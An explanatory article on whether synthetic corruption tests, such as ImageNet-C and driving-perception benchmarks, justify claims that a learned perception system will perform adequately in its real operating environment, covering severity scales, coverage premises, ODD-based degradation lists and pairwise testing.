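# Justifying that a set of test perturbations covers the real operating environment of a learned perception system

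## Corruption tests and the claim that they cover an environment

A learned perception system is a program that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Engineers train it on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The readings may come from cameras, radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. For example, a pedestrian detector in a car might receive one image at a time from a camera behind the windscreen and return a set of rectangles, each with a confidence score. The car treats a rectangle as a person if its score exceeds a threshold that the engineers set before release. Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its rectangles that contain a person.

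Developers usually report a detector's clean accuracy, which is its score on unaltered test images from the same collection as the training images. Images on the road will differ from these. Any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives is called distribution shift. Examples include a new city or a winter in which everyone wears dark coats. A degradation is a narrower kind of change, a real loss of input quality caused by weather, light, dirt, wear or a sensor fault.

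Manufacturers limit what a system must handle by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they designed it for. For the pedestrian detector, the ODD might be town roads, day and night, at up to 50 km/h, in rain but not in snow. The operating environment is the conditions the car actually meets, which may be wider than the ODD. For example, sleet can begin halfway through a journey, and insects collect on the windscreen even if the ODD doesn't mention them.

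Testing in real bad weather is slow and expensive. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) also note in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* that teams recorded the existing bad-weather datasets in different cities, with different vehicles and sensors, so a drop in score may come from the weather or from these other differences. Engineers therefore alter clean images instead. A corruption is a synthetic alteration, such as added noise, blur or fog, that leaves the correct answer unchanged. A pedestrian in the image is still in the same place, so any loss of recall must come from the alteration. A perturbation set is the chosen list of corruptions and the range of severities at which each is tested.

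Corruption tests are a sound way to find weaknesses, but it is harder to judge how much evidence a pass provides. The coverage claim is that passing the tests in a perturbation set is good evidence of adequate performance throughout the operating environment.

### How a corruption test works

The model for most later work is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built for image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a photograph. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

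- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of the test set. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption from image to image, so no two photographs have the same fog cloud.

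The test itself is short. The engineer takes a classifier that has not trained on these corruptions and records its error rate on clean images. The next step is to record its error rate E(s,c) for each corruption c at each severity s. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

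The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7. Its corruption error is 57 for brightness, 66 for fog and 89 for frosted glass blur.

A network can have a lower mCE because it makes fewer errors on clean images, even if corruption degrades its accuracy just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its corrupted error rates before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure, which means it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does, even though it makes fewer errors on corrupted images. Anyone who uses a robustness score as evidence about performance on a road needs to know which of the two measures it is.

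Hendrycks and Dietterich also define corruption robustness differently from how they measure it. Their formal definition is the expected accuracy over corruptions drawn according to their approximate real-world frequency. This is an average-case measure, unlike tests against adversarial images, which look for the worst small change an attacker could make. The mCE, however, weights all 15 corruption types equally and adds up the five severities without weighting them, and no particular environment has those proportions.

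Weighting corruptions by how often they occur can make a large difference to the results. Suppose one pedestrian detector misses 10% of people in fog and 30% in heavily compressed images, while a second misses 30% in fog and 10% in compressed images. If both corruptions are weighted equally, each detector misses 20%. In a harbour town where fog is nine times as common as bad compression, the first misses 12% of people in degraded images and the second misses 28%.

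### What the benchmark papers give as reasons for their lists

Hendrycks and Dietterich give two reasons for choosing their 15 corruption types. The corruptions are "frequently encountered in natural images", and they are diverse and numerous enough that progress on them should indicate a general gain in robustness. For most types, they also briefly say where the effect arises: Gaussian noise in low light, impulse noise from bit errors, frost on a lens or window. These explanations are reasons to think the effects are real, but they don't include how often each one occurs. ImageNet-C was designed to compare classifiers, not to certify a car. A fixed public list suits that comparison well because it stops researchers from choosing tests that favor their own method.

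Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the corruptions to three detection datasets, including Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Later benchmarks used the same method with different corruptions. Dong and colleagues designed theirs for 3D detectors, which locate objects in space using cameras, lidar or both. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, covered only lidar. *PoseBench* (2024) covers models that locate the joints of people and animals. Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, altered video from a car's forward-facing camera, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested detectors that search drone images for missing people.

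| Source | System tested | Types | Severities | How the list is organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Image classifiers | 15 | 5 | Noise, blur, weather, digital |
| Li and colleagues | Lidar detectors | 25 | 6 | Simulated physical effects such as rain, snow and sensor noise |
| Dong and colleagues | 3D detectors (camera, lidar, both) | 27 | 5 | Weather, sensor, motion, object, alignment |
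| *PoseBench* | Pose estimation | 10 | 5 | Blur and noise, compression and colour loss, lighting, masks |
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani | Drone person detectors | 9 | 3 | Flood, wildfire, storm, earthquake |
| Aher | Driving video | 12 | 5 | Weather, optical, sensor |

Dong and colleagues object that many of the earlier corruptions are hypothetical and unrealistic for driving. They group their own corruptions by source, with four types from weather, ten from sensors, three from motion, eight from objects (such as an unusual shape or a poorly reflecting surface) and two from misalignment between camera and lidar. They give a concrete mechanism for several of these. For instance, bumps in the road shake the sensors out of alignment, and the team behind one driving dataset had to recalibrate almost every day.

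They then say that the 27 types cover "the majority of real-world corruption cases". To support this, they cite an overview picture of the 27 types, which cannot show what share of real cases the list contains. A few pages later they say that enumerating all real-world corruptions is impossible. Practical limits also shaped the list. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, they could apply only 24 types because it has annotations only for the area in front of the car and lacks the timestamps and position data that the other three require.

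Aher justifies his choice of corruptions more briefly. He adapted the corruption models of Hendrycks and Dietterich to the geometry, dynamic range and motion of a forward-facing car camera, and he lists degradations that such cameras encounter in use: low light, glare, blur, noise, bad weather, compression and partial blockage of the lens. This gives a reason to include each of the twelve types, but not to leave out others. Aher also acknowledges that the clean footage is limited. It consists of ten clips of about four seconds each, recorded in Michigan on two days in April 2026, none of them in rain or snow.

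The choice of list determines which conditions the pedestrian detector is tested on. Of the 27 types in Dong and colleagues' list, twelve apply to a system that has only cameras. Aher's list also has twelve, and about six match: fog, rain, snow, strong sun, motion blur and Gaussian noise. Aher also includes low light, lens blockage, defocus, over- and underexposure and JPEG compression, which Dong and colleagues leave out. They instead include two other kinds of noise, fast-moving objects, and objects that are sheared, rescaled or rotated. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents a third list in its RoboBEV benchmark, with eight types that include complete camera failure and missing frames but not rain. The detector could therefore pass RoboBEV without being tested on synthetic rain, and pass Dong and colleagues' tests without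 being tested on artificially darkened images.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani instead started with the disasters that cause an agency to launch a search drone, then modelled their effects on an image, such as smoke, dust, muddy water, sun glint and darkness. A test can then show, for example, a loss of recall in wildfire smoke, which an operator can act on. This is closer to the practice of safety engineers, who derive their test list from the stated conditions of use. They acknowledge that they chose the severities to range from mild to severe and did not fit them to measurements from real incidents.

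### What a severity number stands for

In most benchmarks, a severity level is an index into a table of program settings. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged animals, creates fog at severity 3 by blending the picture with a white canvas at a weight of 0.28, and reduces brightness at severity 3 by multiplying by 0.55. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), which concerns driving models that combine images and language, has three levels, and its "hard" fog setting is level 5 of an image-editing library plus a grey mask at 50%. An engineer cannot tell from either fog setting how many metres a driver could see.

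Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how far each setting actually changes an image. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a lower figure means a stronger change. They compared two toolkits that both offer a corruption named Gaussian blur:

- at severity 1, one toolkit brings the image down to 27.5 dB and the other makes no measurable change
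- at severity 3, the figures are 22.9 and 27.4 dB
- at severity 5, they are close together, at 20.8 and 21.3 dB.

Within one toolkit, a higher severity level can also be milder than the one below it. For frosted glass blur in the ImageNet-C style, the five severities measure 23.5, 23.7, 20.9, 21.3 and 20.8 dB, so the second is slightly milder than the first, and the fourth is milder than the third.

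Becker and colleagues warn that such measures describe the image and do not predict how hard the task becomes. For example, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's strongest smoke and strongest dust leave almost the same contrast in the image, but one detector, YOLOv11, finds 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

Severity can have a physical unit, such as millimetres of rain per hour. Vinaykumar and Kamasani use one for darkness, with three levels that reduce exposure by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, where each stop halves the light. An engineer with a light meter can compare these levels with a real street at dusk. If severity is only an index from 1 to 5, the claim that a pedestrian detector "passes fog up to severity 3" has no meaning outside the toolkit that produced the fog.

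The condition that the correct answer stays the same also needs checking. Elastic distortion stretches small regions of an image, which does not affect a label such as "frog". For a detector, however, the correct answer is a set of rectangles, and Becker and colleagues point out that the usual procedure does not move the rectangles along with the pixels, so part of the measured loss is an error in the test. At high severity, an object may still be labelled but no longer visible in the image. If a detector finds nobody in a very dark image, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the detector failed or the camera never recorded the person.

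### Three meanings of "cover"

The claim that a perturbation set covers an environment can mean any of three things, and each requires its own evidence.

In one sense, a test set covers an environment if it includes a corruption for every real condition. For a pedestrian detector, the engineer goes through the operational design domain (ODD), finds rain, darkness and low sun, and confirms that the set has a corruption for each. The engineer can check this by inspection, without running the detector.

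**Every real condition affects the model no worse than some tested one.** Here coverage is a bound on harm, so the tested conditions need not resemble the real ones. If the detector still finds enough people under very heavy synthetic noise, and no drizzle ever hurts it as much, then it will also find enough people in drizzle. However, the bound holds only for the model tested. When Dong and colleagues tested camera-only models on nuScenes, another driving dataset, synthetic snow cut BEVFormer's average precision from 41.7 to 5.7 points, while synthetic strong sun did not lower it at all. The same sun cut the score of a second model, FCOS3D, by more than a quarter. A bound is also useful only if the model passes the test. Total darkness is at least as bad for a camera as any other condition, but it provides no useful bound because every camera-based detector fails in it.

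One meaning of coverage is that **the test score predicts the score in use**. This is the meaning that matters to a person crossing the road. The corruptions can be crude and the list short, as long as a detector that does well in the test does correspondingly well in the street.

In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone study, the tests covered darkness in the inventory sense but not in the predictive sense. Darkness was on their list of perturbations, simulated with a model of how a sensor loses light and gains noise. At the strongest level, YOLOv11 found nobody. They then fine-tuned the detector (trained it further) on images darkened at the two milder levels. Its recall at the strongest level, which it had not seen in training, rose from 0 to 0.188, or almost one person in five. On 300 real night images from a different drone dataset, which contain 759 people, the original version found 2 of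 them and the fine-tuned version found 4.

The detector was trained on staged rescue scenes, while the real images show lit city streets with pedestrians of a different size. Without a daytime comparison on the same streets, it is unclear how much of the failure comes from darkness and how much from the change of scene, so the result does not show that the synthetic darkness was a poor imitation. Whatever the cause, an agency that relied on the improved score would have been badly misled.

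Before fine-tuning, the synthetic score was a good guide to performance at night: the score was zero, and the detector found almost nobody in real night scenes. It stopped being a good guide once the detector had trained on the same kind of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in 2019 that fitting a model directly to the tested corruption types leads researchers to overestimate its robustness. They asked researchers not to train on the 15 test types, and supplied four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for tuning and checking. Developers who want a safe car have good reason to train on synthetic fog and darkness, so detectors will often be tested on the kinds of corruption they trained on.

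### The coverage claim as six premises

For the coverage claim to hold in the predictive sense, several conditions must all be true. The conditions listed below are a reconstruction, not a quotation from any of these papers.

1. The list contains every degradation that matters, alone and in combination.
2. The tested corruptions can stand for the untested ones.
3. Each corruption resembles the real condition it stands for, at the severities that occur.
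4. Results in the tests predict results in real conditions.
5. Results hold between the tested points, so that a detector which passes at two neighbouring severities also passes at those in between.
6. What lies outside the set is rare, or something catches it before it does harm.

The words "in combination" in premise 1 matter because most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, while a real night in a flooded town brings darkness, rain and glare together. Dong and colleagues tested one pair, camera noise and lidar noise, on a detector that uses both sensors. The detector coped well with either kind of noise alone, but under both it did worse than detectors that use only lidar, which camera noise does not affect.

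When no list of perturbations is complete, Premise 2 has to rest on the perturbations being "diverse and numerous". Similar appearance is weak support for the premise. Becker and colleagues note that a detector that withstands Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from motion or an out-of-focus lens, because the physical causes leave different patterns in the image.

Premise 3 concerns how closely the perturbed images resemble real ones, whereas premise 4 concerns whether test scores predict performance in real conditions. In real fog, the light that reaches the camera from an object fades with distance, so as fog thickens, a person fifty metres away disappears long before one at ten. Blending the whole image with white fades both equally, so it imitates fog poorly and premise 3 fails. Premise 4 may still hold if the detectors that do best under the white blend also do best in real fog. The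 blend is then a usable proxy for testing in real fog. Michaelis and colleagues make a claim of this sort when they report that gains on their synthetic corruptions go with gains in real rain, snow and fog.

The two premises need different checks, and RoboBEV reports one of each. It compares the pixel distributions of synthetic and real images, which gives evidence about resemblance. It also tests whether training on the corruptions helps a detector in unfamiliar conditions, which gives evidence about performance. A good result on the first check does not make the second unnecessary, because a corruption can look realistic to a person and still give a misleading score if the detector reacts to some detail that people overlook.

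Premise 5 can fail before the first tested point. In the drone study, the RT-DETR detector found 79% of the people in clear high-altitude images but none at severity 1, the mildest level of darkness, where about a third of the light remained. The entire drop occurred between the unaltered image and severity 1, where the benchmark has no measurements. An engineer with only those two results could not tell whether the detector fails at sunset or an hour later.

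The pedestrian detector can satisfy either half of premise 6. If sleet is very rare on the roads in question, a poor result in sleet may be tolerable. If it is not, some part of the system has to detect the sleet and slow the car or hand over control. The detector's own output may not reveal the problem. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that under most corruptions their detectors missed people but still placed rectangles accurately around those they found, so an empty result looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has missed everyone. For darkness they propose a cheap light sensor on the aircraft, but few other degradations are so simple to measure.

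How much each premise is needed varies from case to case. An engineer with strong evidence that a few corruptions stand for many (premise 2) can accept a shorter list (premise 1). Direct evidence that test scores track road results (premise 4) makes resemblance less important, but only for the conditions and kinds of detector in which someone has checked it. A reliable monitor for unfamiliar conditions (premise 6) makes all the other premises somewhat less necessary, but the car stops or hands over control more often.

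## Listing the degradations and their combinations

An assessor cannot confirm premise 1, that the list of degradations is complete, just by reading the list, because omissions aren't visible in it. The evidence has to come from how the engineers built the list. For the pedestrian detector, they could start from the stated operating conditions, the path of light through the camera, published research, or recordings of earlier journeys, each of which tends to miss different degradations.

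### Starting from the operational design domain

The most direct way to list the degradations is to go through the ODD and write down a corruption for each condition that could spoil an image. A standard vocabulary makes this easier. An early one was BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification numbered PAS 1883, which BSI describes as a "minimum hierarchical taxonomy". Its content contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, and BSI withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025. The replacement, BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025), is a guide to using the international standard.

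ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) arranges operating conditions in a tree, with branches for fixed features such as road types, lanes and junctions, and for things that change, including weather, airborne particles, light and traffic. The standard also has rules for writing an operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only when another condition holds. For example, the ODD might allow rain of up to 10 mm per hour, but only when the vehicle is travelling below 50 km/h.

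The tree helps an engineer avoid forgetting a whole kind of weather, but its branches mostly describe the car's surroundings. An engineer who stops at the ODD may therefore never list a scratched lens or a camera knocked out of position. The method also requires an ODD with limits, and ISO notes that a level 5 system, which could drive anywhere, has an unlimited ODD.

A single entry can also include several degradations. Rain darkens the sky, leaves drops on the windscreen, makes the road reflect headlights and causes spray behind lorries. If the engineer adds only one corruption, which draws streaks across the image, the set has an entry for rain but tests only one of its effects.

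### Following the light through the camera

Another way to list degradations is to work out how each stage between the scene and the detector's output could deviate from normal. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, did this with a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method safety engineers already used in the chemical industry. The analyst divides a system into parts, lists the parameters of each part, and combines every parameter with a set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". Experts then decide what each combination would mean in practice.

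In their model, light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, strikes objects and reaches the camera's optics. The camera's electronics turn it into data, and an algorithm processes the data. With a separate part for interactions between several objects, this gives seven parts. They have 52 parameters between them, and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. For example:

- "more" applied to the intensity of a light source means that the light is stronger than expected, which overexposes the objects it falls on
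- "no" applied to the texture of an object means a uniform surface, such as a blank wall, where an algorithm finds nothing to match between two images
- "as well as" applied to the camera's aperture means that light bounces between the lenses and projects the outline of the aperture onto the image, where an algorithm may mistake it for an object.

An engineer who thinks only about weather would probably miss the third example. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year and produced 947 entries. Some combinations had several meanings, so they produced more than one entry.

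Zendel and colleagues then used the list to examine existing test data for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. Six experts judged that 289 of the listed hazards were relevant, 552 were not, and 106 could not be settled from the test data alone. Of the 289 relevant hazards, they found 34 in one set of indoor scenes, 57 in a newer one, and only 76, about a quarter, in KITTI, the driving dataset.

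They also checked whether the hazards cause difficulty by marking the hazardous areas in the images and running six stereo algorithms. Depending on the algorithm and dataset, wrong pixels were 1.05 to 2.23 times as common in the marked areas as in the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the area does not explain the difference. Zendel et al. (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, repeated the exercise with nine algorithms and five datasets and again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

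These experiments are good evidence that the listed hazards matter, but they cannot show that the list is complete, because the annotators looked only for hazards already on it. Zendel and colleagues expected to add entries from tests and from systems in use. By the time of Zendel's 2023 dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the list had more than 1,000 entries.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, concentrated on the camera itself. They used a parameter diagram, a chart that quality engineers draw to show what can disturb a product. It calls every such disturbance a noise factor, whether or not it makes an image grainy. They identified 30 noise factors for car cameras, in five groups:

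- piece-to-piece variation, such as a lens that the factory aligned badly
- change over time, such as ageing electronics or a mounting that vibration has loosened
- usage, such as scratches, dirt or a displaced camera
- environment, such as extreme temperature or low light
- interaction with other systems, such as an unstable power supply or the distortion from a curved windscreen.

They classified each factor by whether it disturbs the camera's frame rate, the number of dropped frames, the brightness and colour of pixels, or the position of pixels. If a factor's effect on the image is unknown, it has to be measured. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) describes new laboratory methods for such measurements and includes data from winter test campaigns.

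The parameter diagram covers some of what an ODD leaves out, especially manufacturing faults and wear, but it is also incomplete. Its 30 factors came from practical experience and expert advice about regular degradation. Experts worked carefully on both this list and CV-HAZOP, but only CV-HAZOP includes reflections that make a ghost object appear in the image.

### Collecting what other researchers have tested

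Engineers can also compile a list from the literature. For *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco searched for papers on image perturbations and found 2,943. They ranked the papers by citations and date, read from the top, and stopped once ten studies in a row had added nothing new. The 20 relevant sources they found yielded 38 categories of perturbation, which they sorted into eight groups: noise, blur, weather, distortion, geometric changes, graphic patterns, colour changes and images from generative models.

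The stopping rule is a reasonable sign that the search covered the literature, but the literature reflects what researchers found interesting or easy to program. The 38 categories include zigzag lines, dotted lines and cartoon-like outlines, but not rain. Many of the sources also reuse the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, so agreement between papers is weaker evidence than it appears.

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 32 of the categories. They left out those that made the correct answer unclear, such as turning the image upside down, and one that took too long to compute. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene themselves, then used the previous setting as the maximum severity. They divided the range up to that maximum into five equal steps.

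The two driver-assistance systems tested were SegFormer and DAVE-2. SegFormer labels every pixel in an image as road, vehicle and so on. It was scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. DAVE-2 steers a car and controls its speed from camera images. It was trained separately in two driving simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and scored by how often it completed a road. The table gives selected results, averaged over the five severities.

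| Perturbation | SegFormer, IoU | DAVE-2 in Udacity, roads completed | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, roads completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise was one of the two worst perturbations for SegFormer but had little effect on whether DAVE-2 finished a road. Snow had little effect on SegFormer but reduced the number of roads DAVE-2 finished, though only in one simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulators differ because they model the car's movement differently. Zigzag lines made DAVE-2's steering less steady but changed neither the number of roads it completed nor SegFormer's score, although the paper's abstract states that all categories of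 perturbation expose weaknesses.

For premise 1, an engineer should not remove a degradation from the list just because another system tolerated it. Higher contrast caused DAVE-2 to fail on almost half of its runs in Donkey Car, although it looks harmless in the SegFormer results.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both systems further on perturbed images, and both improved in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain and from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog. This suggests that a list of perturbations without rain can still help a system cope with rain. However, the extra training also used new scenes and roads, and both systems improved in clear conditions too. Lambertenghi and colleagues report no comparison with a system trained on the same new scenes without perturbations, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the perturbations.

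### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Expert lists include only the conditions that experts think of. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the operational design domain (ODD) from records of conditions the system has encountered. Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter, such as rainfall, light level or speed for a car.

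Around each recorded point they place a bell-shaped function. It equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They then combine the functions α₁ to α_N into a single score for any condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A single nearby record is enough to bring the score close to 1. The condition counts as part of the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-back records, choosing a value that excludes no more than a stated share of them, for example 10%. The bells are wider where records lie close together and narrower around isolated records, so one odd reading does not add a large area to the ODD.

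The main advantage is that the data show which conditions occur together. If heavy rain and bright sun rarely coincide on the roads in question, few records will contain both. A simpler method, such as taking the convex hull (the smallest convex region containing all the points), would include such empty regions. In a test with records from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points in a region that the researchers had deliberately excluded. Their own method accepted 4%, and less than 1% after they supplied examples of excluded conditions.

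In the same tests, Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones, and the true ODD was known in both cases. Nearly every condition the method accepted was inside the ODD. But it recognised only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD. The data were aircraft positions and speeds, not camera images, and nobody has shown how the method would perform on camera degradations.

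A car manufacturer would have the same problem with a test fleet that drove only from April to October. The records would contain no ice and very little darkness in the evening rush hour. They would also contain only the parameters someone chose to measure. If the fleet did not record dirt on the lens, dirt would be missing from the list however far the cars drove. Christensen and colleagues also warn that their ODD shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. They leave the judgement of safety to separate work, such as that described in ISO 21448 for road vehicles.

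### From a list to a grid of situations

Premise 1 also requires combinations of degradations, however the engineers obtain their list. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose organising these combinations using a method called situation coverage in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. The engineer divides the operating conditions into a grid and makes sure that the safety requirements account for every cell.

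They start from the noise factors of Li, Chan and colleagues and remove any that affect only the frame rate or the number of dropped frames, reasoning that these do not change the content of an image. This is debatable, because a detector that receives no new frame for half a second will not detect a child stepping off the kerb in that time. RoboBEV does test missing frames. Their table has 22 factors. Fourteen have two states, such as normal and misaligned, and eight have three, such as no scratching, light scratching that the detector can tolerate, and heavy scratching that impairs it.

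To make a grid, they multiply the states within each of the five groups.

| Group | Factors | States | All combinations | Published grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | 5 | 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 | 72 | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 | 36 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 | 144 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 | 12 |
| System interaction | 4 | 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 | 24 | 24 |

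Only the usage grid has fewer rows than the full number of combinations, because Shahbeigi and colleagues remove rows they consider impossible. They note in their table, for example, that vehicle impact occurs together with a misplaced camera. If this means that an impact always moves the camera, every row with an impact and a correctly placed camera must be removed. The other four factors in the group have 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations of states, so the rule removes 36 rows and leaves 108.

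The table includes two more rules for this group: scratches occur together with obstructions, and altered vehicle dynamic settings occur together with misplacement. The researchers did not apply these the same way as the first, since the second published row has altered dynamic settings without misplacement and the third has a light scratch without an obstruction. Applying all three rules strictly would leave 70 rows.

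It is safer to prune only combinations that are logically or physically impossible, such as a car in the second lane of a one-lane road, because rules that usually hold can have exceptions. A car can hit a bollard without moving its camera, so a rule that removes this case removes a real situation. Shahbeigi and colleagues write that scratches and obstructions "often co-occur", which implies that they can also occur separately.

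Each row of a grid then becomes part of a safety requirement. In the paper's example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all the conditions in that row. This is clearly better than a general requirement to be "robust", because an assessor can take one row, such as a lightly scratched lens with everything else normal, and ask for the test result.

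It is a position paper, however, and the grids have not been used in a real project. The expert input comes from an assumed consultation with sensor engineers and safety assessors, which the researchers use to show how the process would work. The table also omits reflections that cause ghost objects, a gap it inherits from its source.

The five grids have 252 rows in total, but each one combines factors only within its own group. Lens scratches belong to usage and low light belongs to environment, so no row contains both. Yet a driver who has looked through a scratched windscreen at night knows that the combination is worse than either alone, because the scratches scatter the light of oncoming headlamps. To include every combination across the groups, the engineer has to multiply the grids:

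72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568

Testing every situation at one per second would take about two and a half years, and each situation needs many images. The states are also coarse. Adding a "medium" level to the three-state factors would multiply the total, and the problem becomes worse if severity varies continuously.

To turn a row of the grid into a test, someone has to produce images that combine all of its degradations, applied in the order they occur in a real camera. Fog acts on the light before it reaches the lens, a scratch acts at the lens, and electronic noise comes last. If a program adds the noise first and the fog second, the fog hides some of the noise, which cannot happen in reality. The sequence of parts in CV-HAZOP is a convenient guide to the order.

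### Covering every pair

Engineers who test hardware and software have long faced the same problem of too many combinations to test. They usually use t-way combinatorial testing, in which every combination of states of any t factors appears in at least one test. With t = 2, also known as pairwise testing, there must be a test with low light and a scratched lens, another with low light and a clean lens, and so on for every pair of factors. This requires far fewer tests than testing every combination of all the factors, because each test covers many pairs. For example, a single test that sets 22 factors covers 231 pairs.

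Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into a measure for test data. In the simplest version, k-projection coverage is:

the number of k-way combinations present in the data ÷ the number of k-way combinations that are possible

An engineer can also weight the conditions. If rain and night each have a weight of 3, full coverage of pairs requires 3 × 3 = 9 images of rain at night. Images beyond that number do not raise the score, so a team cannot make up for missing rain images by adding sunny ones. The engineer has to choose the weights, which could reflect how often a condition occurs or how dangerous it is.

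Cheng and colleagues give the example of 20 conditions with three values each, which have 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values. Their formula gives 30,780 triples, although the paper prints 10,260. Their smaller example, for a detector of vehicles ahead, has six conditions: the weather, the curve of the lane, the number of lanes, the lane in use, whether there is a car in front, and whether there is an oncoming car. These conditions allow 72 full combinations. Starting with five existing images, they used an optimisation program to choose the most useful next image each time, and covered all the pairs with six more, for a total of eleven images.

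The same method works on Shahbeigi and colleagues' table. Two three-state factors have nine combinations, and each test can contain only one of them, so we need at least nine tests. Nine are also enough for the usage group. If we keep the rule that an impact always moves the camera, the following set contains every permitted pair.

| Test | Obstruction | Scratch | Misplaced | Impact | Contaminants | Dynamic settings |
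|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal |
| 2 | None | Low | Yes | No | No | Altered |
| 3 | None | High | No | No | No | Normal |
| 4 | Low | None | No | No | No | Altered |
| 5 | Low | Low | Yes | Yes | No | Normal |
| 6 | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes | Normal |
| 7 | High | None | Yes | No | No | Normal |
| 8 | High | Low | No | No | Yes | Altered |
| 9 | High | High | Yes | Yes | No | Altered |

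These nine tests replace the 108 rows of the usage grid. For all 22 factors, 18 tests are enough to cover every pair, while covering every full combination would take more than 80 million. The 18 tests also include pairs from different groups, such as low light and a scratched lens, which the five separate grids never contain.

### Failures that pairwise tests miss

Pairwise tests can miss any failure that needs three or more conditions. In the nine tests above, contaminants never occur together with a high obstruction and a high level of scratching, so a detector that fails only under all three would pass. The nine tests contain 161 of the 238 permitted three-way combinations in the usage group, so about a third are missing. The gap is larger for some factors in the full table, where 18 tests can contain at most 18 of the 27 combinations of three three-state factors.

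Testing only pairs of conditions is often an acceptable risk in ordinary software, because one or two particular settings are enough to trigger many faults. For example, a program may crash whenever a certain printer is used with a certain page size. A learned detector can fail more gradually. Suppose the pedestrian detector gives a person a confidence score of 0.80, the threshold is 0.50, and scratches, dirt and low light each reduce the score by 0.12. With any two of them the score is 0.56, so the detector passes every pairwise test. With all three it is 0.44, and the car does not register the person. This failure requires no special interaction between the conditions, because their effects add up. All three can occur together on a grey winter afternoon when the windscreen is dirty and worn.

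An engineer can move to three-way tests, which need at least 18 tests for the usage group instead of nine, but these can still miss failures that need four conditions together. One remedy for gradual failures is to record the detector's confidence score in each test, as well as whether it found the person. A score of 0.56 against a threshold of 0.50 passes the test but shows that the detector was close to missing the person.

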